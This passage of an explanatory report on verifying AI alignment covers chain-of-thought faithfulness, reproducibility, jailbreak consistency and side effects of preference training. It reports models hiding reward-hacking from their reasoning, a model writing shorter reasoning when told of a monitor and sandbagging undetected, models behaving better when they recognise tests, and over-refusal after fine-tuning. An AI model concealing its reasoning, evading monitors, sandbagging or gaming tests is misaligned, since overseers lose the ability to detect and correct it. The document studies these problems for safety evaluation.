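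A claimant would learn even less, since she sees only the letter. Using an approximate keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning but never in its final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that simple word searches can mislead. *Thought Branches* (2025) explains why faithfulness is difficult to judge. A hint might cause one illogical step that the model would otherwise have recognised as a mistake, or it might slightly bias many steps in turn. In the second case, the written steps could lead to the answer even though none of them mentions the hint. To distinguish these cases, the paper proposes restarting the model from different points in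 its reasoning and observing which sentences change the answer.

The objection is reasonable, but it helps the office only a little. If a supposed expert opinion biases every step, the written steps show how the assistant reached its decision but not why it favoured that decision. Anyone asking about its aims needs to know about the bias. People who monitor a model, however, only need reasoning that tends to reveal misbehaviour when it happens, and reasoning that omits much of the model's processing can still do that.

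### When reasoning becomes less informative

If developers reward an assistant for written reasoning that looks good, the reasoning can become less informative. Suppose officials approve 95% of the assistant's decisions if it guesses what they want, and 85% if it applies the law. With one point for each approval, guessing earns an average of 0.95 points and applying the law earns 0.85. The developers notice the guessing in the written reasoning and deduct 0.2 points whenever it appears there. Guessing openly now earns 0.75, which is less than applying the law. But guessing without mentioning it still earns 0.95, so training favours an assistant that still guesses what officials want but no longer reveals this in its reasoning, where the developers had noticed it.

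Training can lead to behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect, even without such a deduction. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, but the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the answer doesn't train a model to write down how it found that answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a widely used model, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitoring systems are less able to detect when Astra misbehaves. OpenAI measured this by giving some monitors only the model's reasoning, others only its actions, and others both, then counting how much misbehaviour each detected. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a substantial decrease in what the reasoning reveals.

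Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and can do far more without written reasoning. In one test, just telling Astra about a monitor led it to write disproportionately short reasoning, which sometimes escaped monitors that read only the reasoning. When OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, so evasion may be limited to tasks that require little written reasoning.

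These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Both claims may be true, since a model can behave better while its reasoning reveals less. But some of the evidence about its behaviour comes from monitors, and fewer flags could mean either that the model misbehaves less or that its reasoning reveals less of the misbehaviour. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the reasoning, so the doubt mainly concerns subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, which can look like an honest mistake.

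The cause is still uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, so the mechanism described above may not be responsible. It is also quite confident that Astra's architecture doesn't explain the increased control, which grew during reinforcement learning. The architecture uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more processing between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper describing the monitoring of written reasoning as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading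 a model's reasoning.

### Evidence and entitlement

People who want to check a system use explanations as evidence, but a claimant needs them to correct an error, appeal or find a missing document. *Explainability of Large Language Models* connects this need with the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection regulation, under which a system should justify its particular decisions. The office would owe the claimant an explanation even if an auditor had proved that the assistant was perfectly aligned.

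The two purposes require different explanations. A claimant gets what she needs from a letter truthfully stating that her income is 40 euros above the limit. An auditor learns almost nothing from that letter about how the assistant decides files that nobody reviews. The auditor might learn a lot from a feature that becomes active whenever a file is unlikely to be reviewed, but a claimant couldn't base an appeal on a list of such features. An office that buys one tool for both purposes should therefore check whether it serves each.

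Neither kind of explanation makes an aim acceptable. If one of the models in *AuditBench* disclosed that it favoured Russia's interests, its users could stop using it, but the model would be no better aligned with them. The same is true of the cost-cutting assistant and its truthful letters. People can learn from an explanation what a system pursues, but they still need a standard, such as the law on housing benefit, to judge whether it should. Clear explanations may even make this judgement worse if readers take clear reasons to be good ones.

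### Verifying values from behaviour

Because explanations are so limited, officials might prefer to rely on behaviour alone. But different aims can produce the same behaviour, as earlier examples showed. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless proves that alignment can be verified without explainability in at least some cases, contrary to what some people conclude.

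They wanted to design a kind of driving test for robots, a short set of questions that would separate aligned robots from misaligned ones. A person's values take the form of a reward function, which gives each situation a number. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that any robot could expect to earn from situation s onwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less, and V(s) the total that this robot can expect. The robot is aligned to within ε if

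V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s.

Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise its own reward function. They also assume that this function is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows too. The tester can then verify exact alignment without seeing the weights, by asking the robot which of two courses of events it prefers.

To see why this works, suppose a benefits assistant's reward is −a for each wrongful refusal and +b for each 1,000 euros saved, and the office doesn't know a or b. An official asks whether it prefers a month with ten wrongful refusals and 50,000 euros saved, or a month with neither. If it prefers the month with neither, then 0 > −10a + 50b, so this one answer rules out every assistant whose b is a fifth of a or more. Further questions narrow the range until only acceptable weights remain. In one example from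 Brown and colleagues, two such questions are enough for a robot that has to cross an island without entering the water.

The result is much weaker if the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given situation. Exact verification is then impossible, because the robot might choose differently the next time. Good behaviour also fits too many reward functions, including one that is always zero. A robot with that reward has no reason to prefer any action, so it could behave perfectly without having any values. In a driving simulation, the best tests based on preferences from an artificial "human" were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. Tests based on real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy in a pilot study.

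Language models don't clearly satisfy these assumptions. The CoinRun agent wasn't maximising a single reward, since one part of it valued the wall and another had learned to go right. A language model's answer to a question about its preferences is just another output, and the models in *AuditBench* had learned not to disclose their planted behaviour when asked. The proofs also don't allow for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, so they don't conflict with Santos-Grueiro's proof that finite behavioural tests can't identify such a model's alignment.

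Researchers can still estimate values from choices if they assume a model of how the choices come about. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with a model of politeness that psychologists had developed for people. In their stories, a speaker has privately rated somebody's cake from one to five stars and has to choose one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". The model assumes that the speaker weighs three things:

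U = ω₁(being informative) + ω₂(being kind) + ω₃(appearing to balance the two well).

Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights for several language models from their answers alone. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and more than they did for people. The estimates therefore describe a model's values under particular instructions, and the benefits assistant might weigh honesty and kindness differently if the office rewrote its prompt.

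Explainability is thus not logically necessary for verifying alignment, but people need some reason to expect that a system will decide unchecked cases as it decided the checked ones. Brown and colleagues assume rationality in their proofs, which provides that reason. The office can't assume that a language model is rational, so it has to look for evidence that the assistant decides reviewed and unreviewed files in the same way. It could do this without any explanation by secretly reviewing a random sample of files that look unlikely to be reviewed. If the assistant could still recognise the sample, the office would need evidence from the assistant's internals or reasoning.

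## What does reproducibility add to a claim that a system is aligned?

Suppose the office carries out this secret review and finds that its assistant decides unreviewed files as carefully as reviewed ones. This result could be luck, so the officials could submit the same files again, the supplier could retrain the assistant on the same data, and a university could repeat the whole study. If the finding holds each time, it is unlikely to be an accident of one random draw, one training run or one team's methods. But repetition can't show that the behaviour is good, because the cost-cutting assistant makes the same unlawful decision every time.

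### The same prompt again

A language model gives every possible next word a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of word i and T is the temperature, the word's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the next word in the assistant's letter can be either "granted", with a score of 2, or "refused", with a score of 1. The probability of "refused" is 27% at a temperature of 1 and 12% at 0.5, and it approaches zero as the temperature does. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the word with the highest score. At higher temperatures, the choice also depends on the seed, a number the software uses to generate its random draws.

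At temperature zero the office should therefore get the same letter every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of addition. A tiny difference can change which of two words with nearly equal scores ranks higher, and the rest of the claimant's letter then continues from a different word.

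The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). After that, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. This made the model slower. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same approach. Suppliers can thus remove variation at temperature zero if they accept a slower model.

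Both birthplaces are correct, so this variation is harmless. Variation matters more if a model refuses a dangerous request on one occasion and helps on another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows how many requests had responses with different labels.

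| Model | Label changed at temperature 0 (%) | Label changed at temperature 1 (%) | Label changed anywhere in 20 responses (%) | Responses that were refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 92.5 |

Qwen3-8B refused most often but was among the least consistent, while Gemma-3-12B refused least often and was the most consistent. How often a model refuses and how consistently it does so should therefore be measured separately. Some of the inconsistency is only between refusing and helping a little. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen found that Llama-3.1-8B's unstable answers were concentrated where the rules are unclear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses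 had the same label for 89% of requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The benefits assistant might likewise be least consistent on claims that the law leaves to the office's discretion.

A low temperature makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Larsen's models gave full help least often at temperature 1, perhaps because their responses were less coherent. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that a higher temperature made versions of Llama more harmful on average but had no clear effect on versions of Mistral.

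### Counting rare failures

Many evaluators test each prompt once. Larsen found that a single response from Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the majority of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. But the majority is a poor standard if even one failure is serious, since 19 refusals and one harmful answer would count as a refusal.

If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees 300 attempts without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For an office that decides 20,000 claims a year, a failure rate of 1% would mean 200 wrong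 decisions.

An attack with a low success rate is also likely to work eventually for someone who can keep trying. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and after 35 attempts it is just over half. Of 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full help at least once, and Larsen estimated that the median one of these would take two attempts. A request that takes two attempts on average works half the time, so in half of these combinations the model gave full help at least as often as not. Twenty responses are too few to measure much rarer failures.

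The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the office runs 30 files ten times each to get its 300 attempts. If the assistant always decides a given file the same way, the repeats add no information, and 30 correct decisions rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Rerunning a file measures how consistently the assistant decides it, but the office needs new files to find out whether the assistant decides other cases well.

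### The same question in another form

A model's answers can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had stable cultural values. The main experiments used temperature zero and averaged three runs, so despite the word "randomness" in the title, the instability was mostly between question formats.

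One experiment used 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or the option's text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Reversing the list of options could therefore change which country a study finds the model closest to.

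Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of job applications rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had some of the largest effects. The results also depended on whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers don't conclude that such evaluations are worthless, and people's survey answers also change with the format. Somebody who claims that a model holds a value should show that the model still shows that value when irrelevant details change. For the benefits assistant, this means testing the same claim with its documents in a different order.

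### Training the system again

An office that uses one assistant needs evidence about that assistant. If the supplier claims that its training method produces aligned assistants, one trained model isn't enough to establish this. The office will also need evidence about the method when the supplier replaces the assistant with a newly trained version.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the networks were almost equally accurate, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images didn't predict which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.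 D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences among ten systems for detecting eye disease, tested on photographs from a new type of camera.

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but differ in other ways. Chance then determines which of these models a training run produces. This is similar to the CoinRun problem, in which the training levels fitted more than one goal, except that here the same process can give a different result each time.

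Language models show the same kind of variation in their safety. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless question-and-answer data, five times each with different seeds, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning always made the models more harmful, but the size of the effect was less reproducible than its direction. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

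The largest study of this question, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), also covers preference training. The researchers started with 75 small models, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, including DPO, changing only the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, with 20 responses to each. For pairs of models, they then correlated how often each prompt got past the models' refusals. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

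| What two models have in common | Correlation of weaknesses | Prompts that reliably work on one model and also on the other (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, new safety training | 0.984 | 75.0 |
| Same pretraining text, new pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9 |
| Different pretraining text and run | 0.779 | 58.7 |

Repeating the safety training had very little effect on which attacks worked, but repeating the pretraining had almost as much effect as switching to different text. The most effective attack on one model was also the most effective on another 67% of the time if the two shared a pretraining run, but only 27% if they were pretrained separately on the same text. A supplier who builds a new base model from the same data should therefore repeat the security tests instead of relying on the old results.

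Publishing the seed doesn't solve the problem either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the new models resembled the original only slightly more than models with different seeds did (0.844 against 0.814). Small numerical differences during training were apparently enough to make the models differ.

These models have at most one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network, and come from one family, so larger models may vary less. Finding out would require training larger models repeatedly. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time, and nobody is likely to repeat the training of a leading system just to compare its weaknesses.

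Other evidence suggests that the average effects of preference training are often stable across seeds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO improved a model's score at describing its own internal activity by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two branches of one pretraining run, one of which ended with 500 million tokens of safety-related text and the other with ordinary web text. After identical preference training, the first branch kept more of its refusals, and this held across three seeds. Results for measured values are mixed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports how much models' agreement with the US Democratic Party varied over three seeds. The typical standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method.

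Such studies often use three seeds, which provide little evidence about rare bad outcomes. If a supplier trains three assistants and all of them turn out well, the same formula as before gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, so the method could still fail more than half the time. Confidence in a training method has to come partly from understanding why it works, because hardly anyone can repeat the training enough times.

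### Repeating somebody else's study

If a company provides a model only over the internet, outsiders can send it prompts but can't retrain it, and may not be able to fix its seed. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but reported its results separately because they had too little control over the fine-tuning to compare it with the open models. The company may also change the model without changing its name. When Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints far more often than an earlier study had reported, a change in the model was one of several possible explanations.

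Wang and colleagues named the exact model versions they tested in *DecodingTrust*, and Khan and colleagues did so for some of their models. This helps outsiders repeat the measurements, but only until the company withdraws those versions. The office could require its supplier to keep every tested version available, or to deposit a copy with an independent body, for as long as claimants can appeal. Open models avoid this problem. Chang and colleagues, for example, published their models' weights and the label for every response, although they withheld the responses.

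Many studies use a language model as a judge to label the answers, and this judge also has to be available and stable. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature zero, but Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the repeated answers inconsistently for nine of them. Setting the judge's temperature to zero would probably reduce this noise, but not a consistent bias. When Larsen compared Haiku with another judge, Llama 3.1 70B, they disagreed on 3,813 of 35,005 responses, and Haiku chose the more serious label in about four fifths of these cases.

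In the study by Chang and colleagues, the judge counted 52.8% of responses to jailbreaks as failures to refuse. After checking a sample of its labels by hand, the team put the figure at about 27.8%. Other researchers using the same judge could have reproduced the wrong figure exactly. The main comparison between models was better supported, because the team's own labels for four of the models showed the same pattern.

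Without error bars, it is hard to tell whether a repetition has succeeded. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of tests passed or failed, typically without a confidence interval. Suppose one assistant behaves safely on 95% of 440 prompts and another on 97%. If their errors are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +4.6 percentage points, so a second study could rank them the other way round. This interval covers only the choice of prompts and leaves out differences between training runs, which reached nine points in the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found.

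### Reproducible but misleading

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked the model to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. When it had to favour one side, its answers showed a ranking of countries, as in the original study. When they added the option "no preference", it chose that option every time. The original finding was reproducible, but the inference that the model has a deep-seated bias depended on leaving out that option.

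The forced choices may still matter. If the office has emergency money for only one of two families, the assistant can't answer "no preference", and a hidden ranking would affect who gets the money. Both results are accurate, but the tests measure different things, and the office should choose the test that resembles the decisions its assistant will make. Repeating a test can't by itself establish construct validity, which is whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure.

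The most troubling case for alignment is a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 20% of claims in ordinary use, but recognises 95% of test files as tests and decides all of those correctly. Its measured error rate is then 0.05 × 20%, or 1%. Any laboratory that repeats the test will also find about 1%. With 3,000 files, the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. A larger study would narrow the interval around 1% and make people more confident in that figure, even though the error rate in ordinary use is 20%.

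Apollo Research had this doubt about its tests of Claude 4.6. Evaluators can count a model's remarks about being tested as a warning, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is, if it takes a harmful action only because it treats the scenario as fiction. The result may be reproducible in either case.

An exact repetition keeps whatever let the assistant recognise the test, so it can't detect this problem. A deliberately different study is more likely to. For example, if the office's secret review gave much worse results than the test files, that would show that the assistant treats the two differently. In Albertoni and colleagues' terms, evidence of alignment therefore needs replication as well as reproduction. Because of the limit that Santos-Grueiro proved, even varied tests can only rule out particular explanations,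 such as the assistant recognising the supplier's standard file format.

Reproducible scores can also be a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests in a self-harm category and 95.1% in a hate and toxicity category. Using their estimates of how common these requests are, the model would fail to refuse about one self-harm request in every 90,000 queries and one hate or toxicity request in every 15,000. The refusal rates are similar, but failures involving hate and toxicity would happen about six times as often. This calculation ignores severity, and a single failure involving self-harm could be much worse.

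### When answers should differ

People sometimes want a model's output to vary. A claimant who didn't understand a letter needs a different explanation, and someone who asks a chatbot for several ways to word an appeal wants real alternatives. On questions where reasonable people disagree, giving millions of users the same answer could also influence public debate more than anyone intended.

Varied output is also useful for testing. If the assistant gives "refused" a probability of 27% at the crucial word, a test at temperature zero will never show a refusal, but claimants will get some if the office runs the assistant at a higher temperature. Evaluators should therefore test with the settings the assistant will have in practice, and sample each answer many times if those settings allow variation.

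Identical behaviour also means that every copy makes the same errors. If an attacker finds a sentence that makes a fully consistent assistant approve any claim, it will work every time, on every office's copy. The study by Chang and colleagues suggests that a partial defence is to have a second model, from a separate pretraining run, check the first model's decisions. About four in ten of the prompts that reliably worked on one model didn't work reliably on another trained on the same text, so the second model would catch some attacks that the first one missed.

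## What happens to the other properties when a model is trained for alignment?

Suppose claimants complain that the benefits assistant's letters are cold, and the supplier retrains it on people's ratings of letters. The new letters are kinder, but they may also be less accurate or reveal more about other people in the household. These unintended changes can occur partly because preference training maximises how highly people rate the letters.

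### What preference training maximises

RLHF usually starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers first fine-tune the model to imitate the preferred ones. The model that stands in for the raters, called the reward model, gives every answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). Developers fit these numbers so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

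In the last stage, developers adjust the main model so that the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

over its own answers is as high as possible. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability before this stage began. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. DPO pursues the same goal.

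If training reaches the maximum, then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward. A property that raters ignore can still become rarer or more common, because it may tend to occur together with something they do reward.

Suppose raters give a kind letter 1 point and a plain one 0, without checking accuracy. Half of the original assistant's letters are kind. Of the kind letters, 60% are accurate, compared with 90% of the plain ones, perhaps because kind letters are less clear about the reason for a refusal. With β at 0.5, the shares change as follows.

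| Letter | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and accurate | 30 | 53 |
| Kind and inaccurate | 20 | 35 |
| Plain and accurate | 45 | 11 |
| Plain and inaccurate | 5 | 1 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 64%, even though no rater preferred an inaccurate letter. A larger penalty (β) for moving away from the starting model reduces both the loss of accuracy and the gain in kindness. With β at 2, accuracy falls only to 71%, but the share of kind letters reaches 62% instead of 88%. If kind letters had been as accurate as plain ones from the start, accuracy would have stayed the same, and if they had been more accurate, it would have risen. The effect on an unrated property therefore depends on the starting model as well as the ratings.

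This calculation covers only prompts like those in the training data. On other prompts, neither the reward nor the penalty applies directly, so the model's behaviour depends on how the training generalises. The imitation stage has no penalty for moving the model away from its starting point.

### RLHF on four older models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) describe *More RLHF, More Trust?* as the first systematic evaluation of such side effects. They tested three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B before alignment training, after the imitation stage, and after either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. The ratings came from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, from which they took about 100,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The reward model agreed with the raters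 on only 69% of new pairs, so it was a noisy measure even of the preferences it was supposed to capture.

| Aspect | Test | Average change | Where most of the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 983 descriptions of wrong acts | Share not recognised as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |
| Stereotype bias | 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose by 150% | Imitation |
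| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% | Imitation |
| Privacy | 1,800 requests for private details | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | About 1,200 openings that invite toxic text | Negligible | Small rise, then a small fall |

The changes in bias, truthfulness and privacy are measured from the models' starting levels. For example, agreement with biased statements rose from less than 0.4 to over 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

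The toxicity result shows how the training stages can work against each other. In the training data, 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected replies were highly toxic. Imitating the preferred replies therefore taught the models some toxicity, and the later stage, which compared preferred replies with rejected ones, then reduced it.

Li and colleagues suggest that bias rose because the training made the models more inclined to agree with users. The same inclination could explain part of the improvement in ethics. The bias test asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and "yes" was always the wrong answer. The ethics test asked whether each of 983 morally wrong acts was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would therefore appear both more biased and more ethical. The privacy prompts gave the models personal details,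 told them not to reveal those details, and then asked for them, so a model more inclined to comply with requests would also be more likely to reveal them.

These experiments didn't test robustness, explainability or reproducibility. Li and colleagues repeated some tests with system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, and the changes went in the same direction, but this only checks that the trends hold under another instruction. They also found that training narrowed the models' range of likely outputs. Llama-7B's perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, fell from 6.38 to 5.72 after PPO and 5.94 after DPO. This probably made repeated answers more alike, and so more reproducible, though it doesn't make the answers better.

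The models are small by today's standards and came before most current safety training. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models but had no direct evidence for this.

### Silent changes to a document

An official might ask the assistant to summarise a letter from a claimant's doctor. If the letter contains a medical claim that the model was trained to treat as false, the official still needs to know what the doctor wrote. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report such claims. They counted a summary as faithful if it gave the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. "Faithful" here means true to the document, rather than true to the model's own workings, as in a faithful explanation.

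The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. The faithfulness gap is the share of agreeing documents that a model summarises faithfully minus the share of contradicting documents that it summarises faithfully. A model that scores 98% on the agreeing documents and 70% on the contradicting ones has a gap of 28 percentage points.

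All 22 models and intermediate training versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The gap was close to zero on disputed political, moral and scientific questions, where models have no firm belief. Larger models in the same family had larger gaps. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a gap of 26.1 points, compared with 7.2 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Nearly all the models did well on the agreeable documents, which shows that they could summarise.

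The gap grew most during DPO. In Tulu-3 70B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage, it rose from 4.2 points after the imitation stage to 31.2 after DPO. It rose from 6.3 to 26.1 in Tulu-3 8B, and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo-3 7B.

The failures also became harder to notice. On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, 90.9% of Tulu-3 70B's summaries were faithful before DPO and 36.3% afterwards. The share of summaries that reversed the claim without any warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest overall gap in direct summarisation, but on these documents it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. An official who gets a refusal knows to read the doctor's letter, but a silently reversed summary gives no such warning. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help,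 because GPT-4o's reasoning often discussed only structure and style.

Silent reversal may be much rarer outside the laboratory. The test documents presented false claims as the findings of large studies, an unusually forceful way to contradict a model. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly, the models were unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mostly by softening the claims. Only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim. The posts weren't paired with versions the models would agree with, so the rates can't show how much of the unfaithfulness came from disagreement.

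### When later training wears alignment away

Developers often train an aligned model further for some other purpose. Training on flawed answers can cause emergent misalignment, but ordinary training can have side effects too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with versions that developers had trained to reason step by step. The comparison shows how well models stay aligned when further training rewards reasoning but not alignment.

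The table gives averages for reasoning models trained in three ways: by imitating worked solutions, by reinforcement learning from their own attempts, and by learning from a stronger reasoning model, which is called distillation.

| Measure (%) | Original models | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
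| Correct moral judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to make a moral judgement | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusals to answer questions about events after the training data | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

The last row is the study's measure of robustness to distribution shift. It covers events the models can't know about, so refusing to answer is usually right. But the models trained on worked solutions also refused 73.6% of questions about earlier events and answered almost none correctly, so their refusals weren't a sign of caution. They also did poorly on moral judgement, largely because they refused to judge. The distilled models refused too rarely and tried to answer most questions about events they couldn't have known about.

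A summary chart by Kini and colleagues shows reasoning models doing worse on all six dimensions tested, with safety falling from 80% to 20%. The safety figures come from distillation, the stereotyping figures from reinforcement learning and the other four sets from training on worked solutions. No single method produced all six declines at that size, and distillation improved privacy. When the prompt included three examples of protecting personal details, the original models leaked such details in 22.4% of cases, the distilled models in 5.1% and the models trained on worked solutions in 82.7%.

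They also measured how far some of the smaller models had moved from their originals, using the same average logarithm as the penalty in preference training. The models that had moved furthest tended to have the worst regressions, but the link was loose. On toxicity prompts the measure was about 357 for a distilled model and 474 for one trained on worked solutions, yet the distilled models as a group were hardly more toxic than their originals. Keeping a model close to its starting point limits harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

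The benefits office is more likely to fine-tune a small model on its own files than to build a reasoning model. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models of 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial texts, in 216 training runs. He measured truthfulness with the benchmark that Li and colleagues used, and safety by the share of 200 harmful requests that a model didn't refuse.

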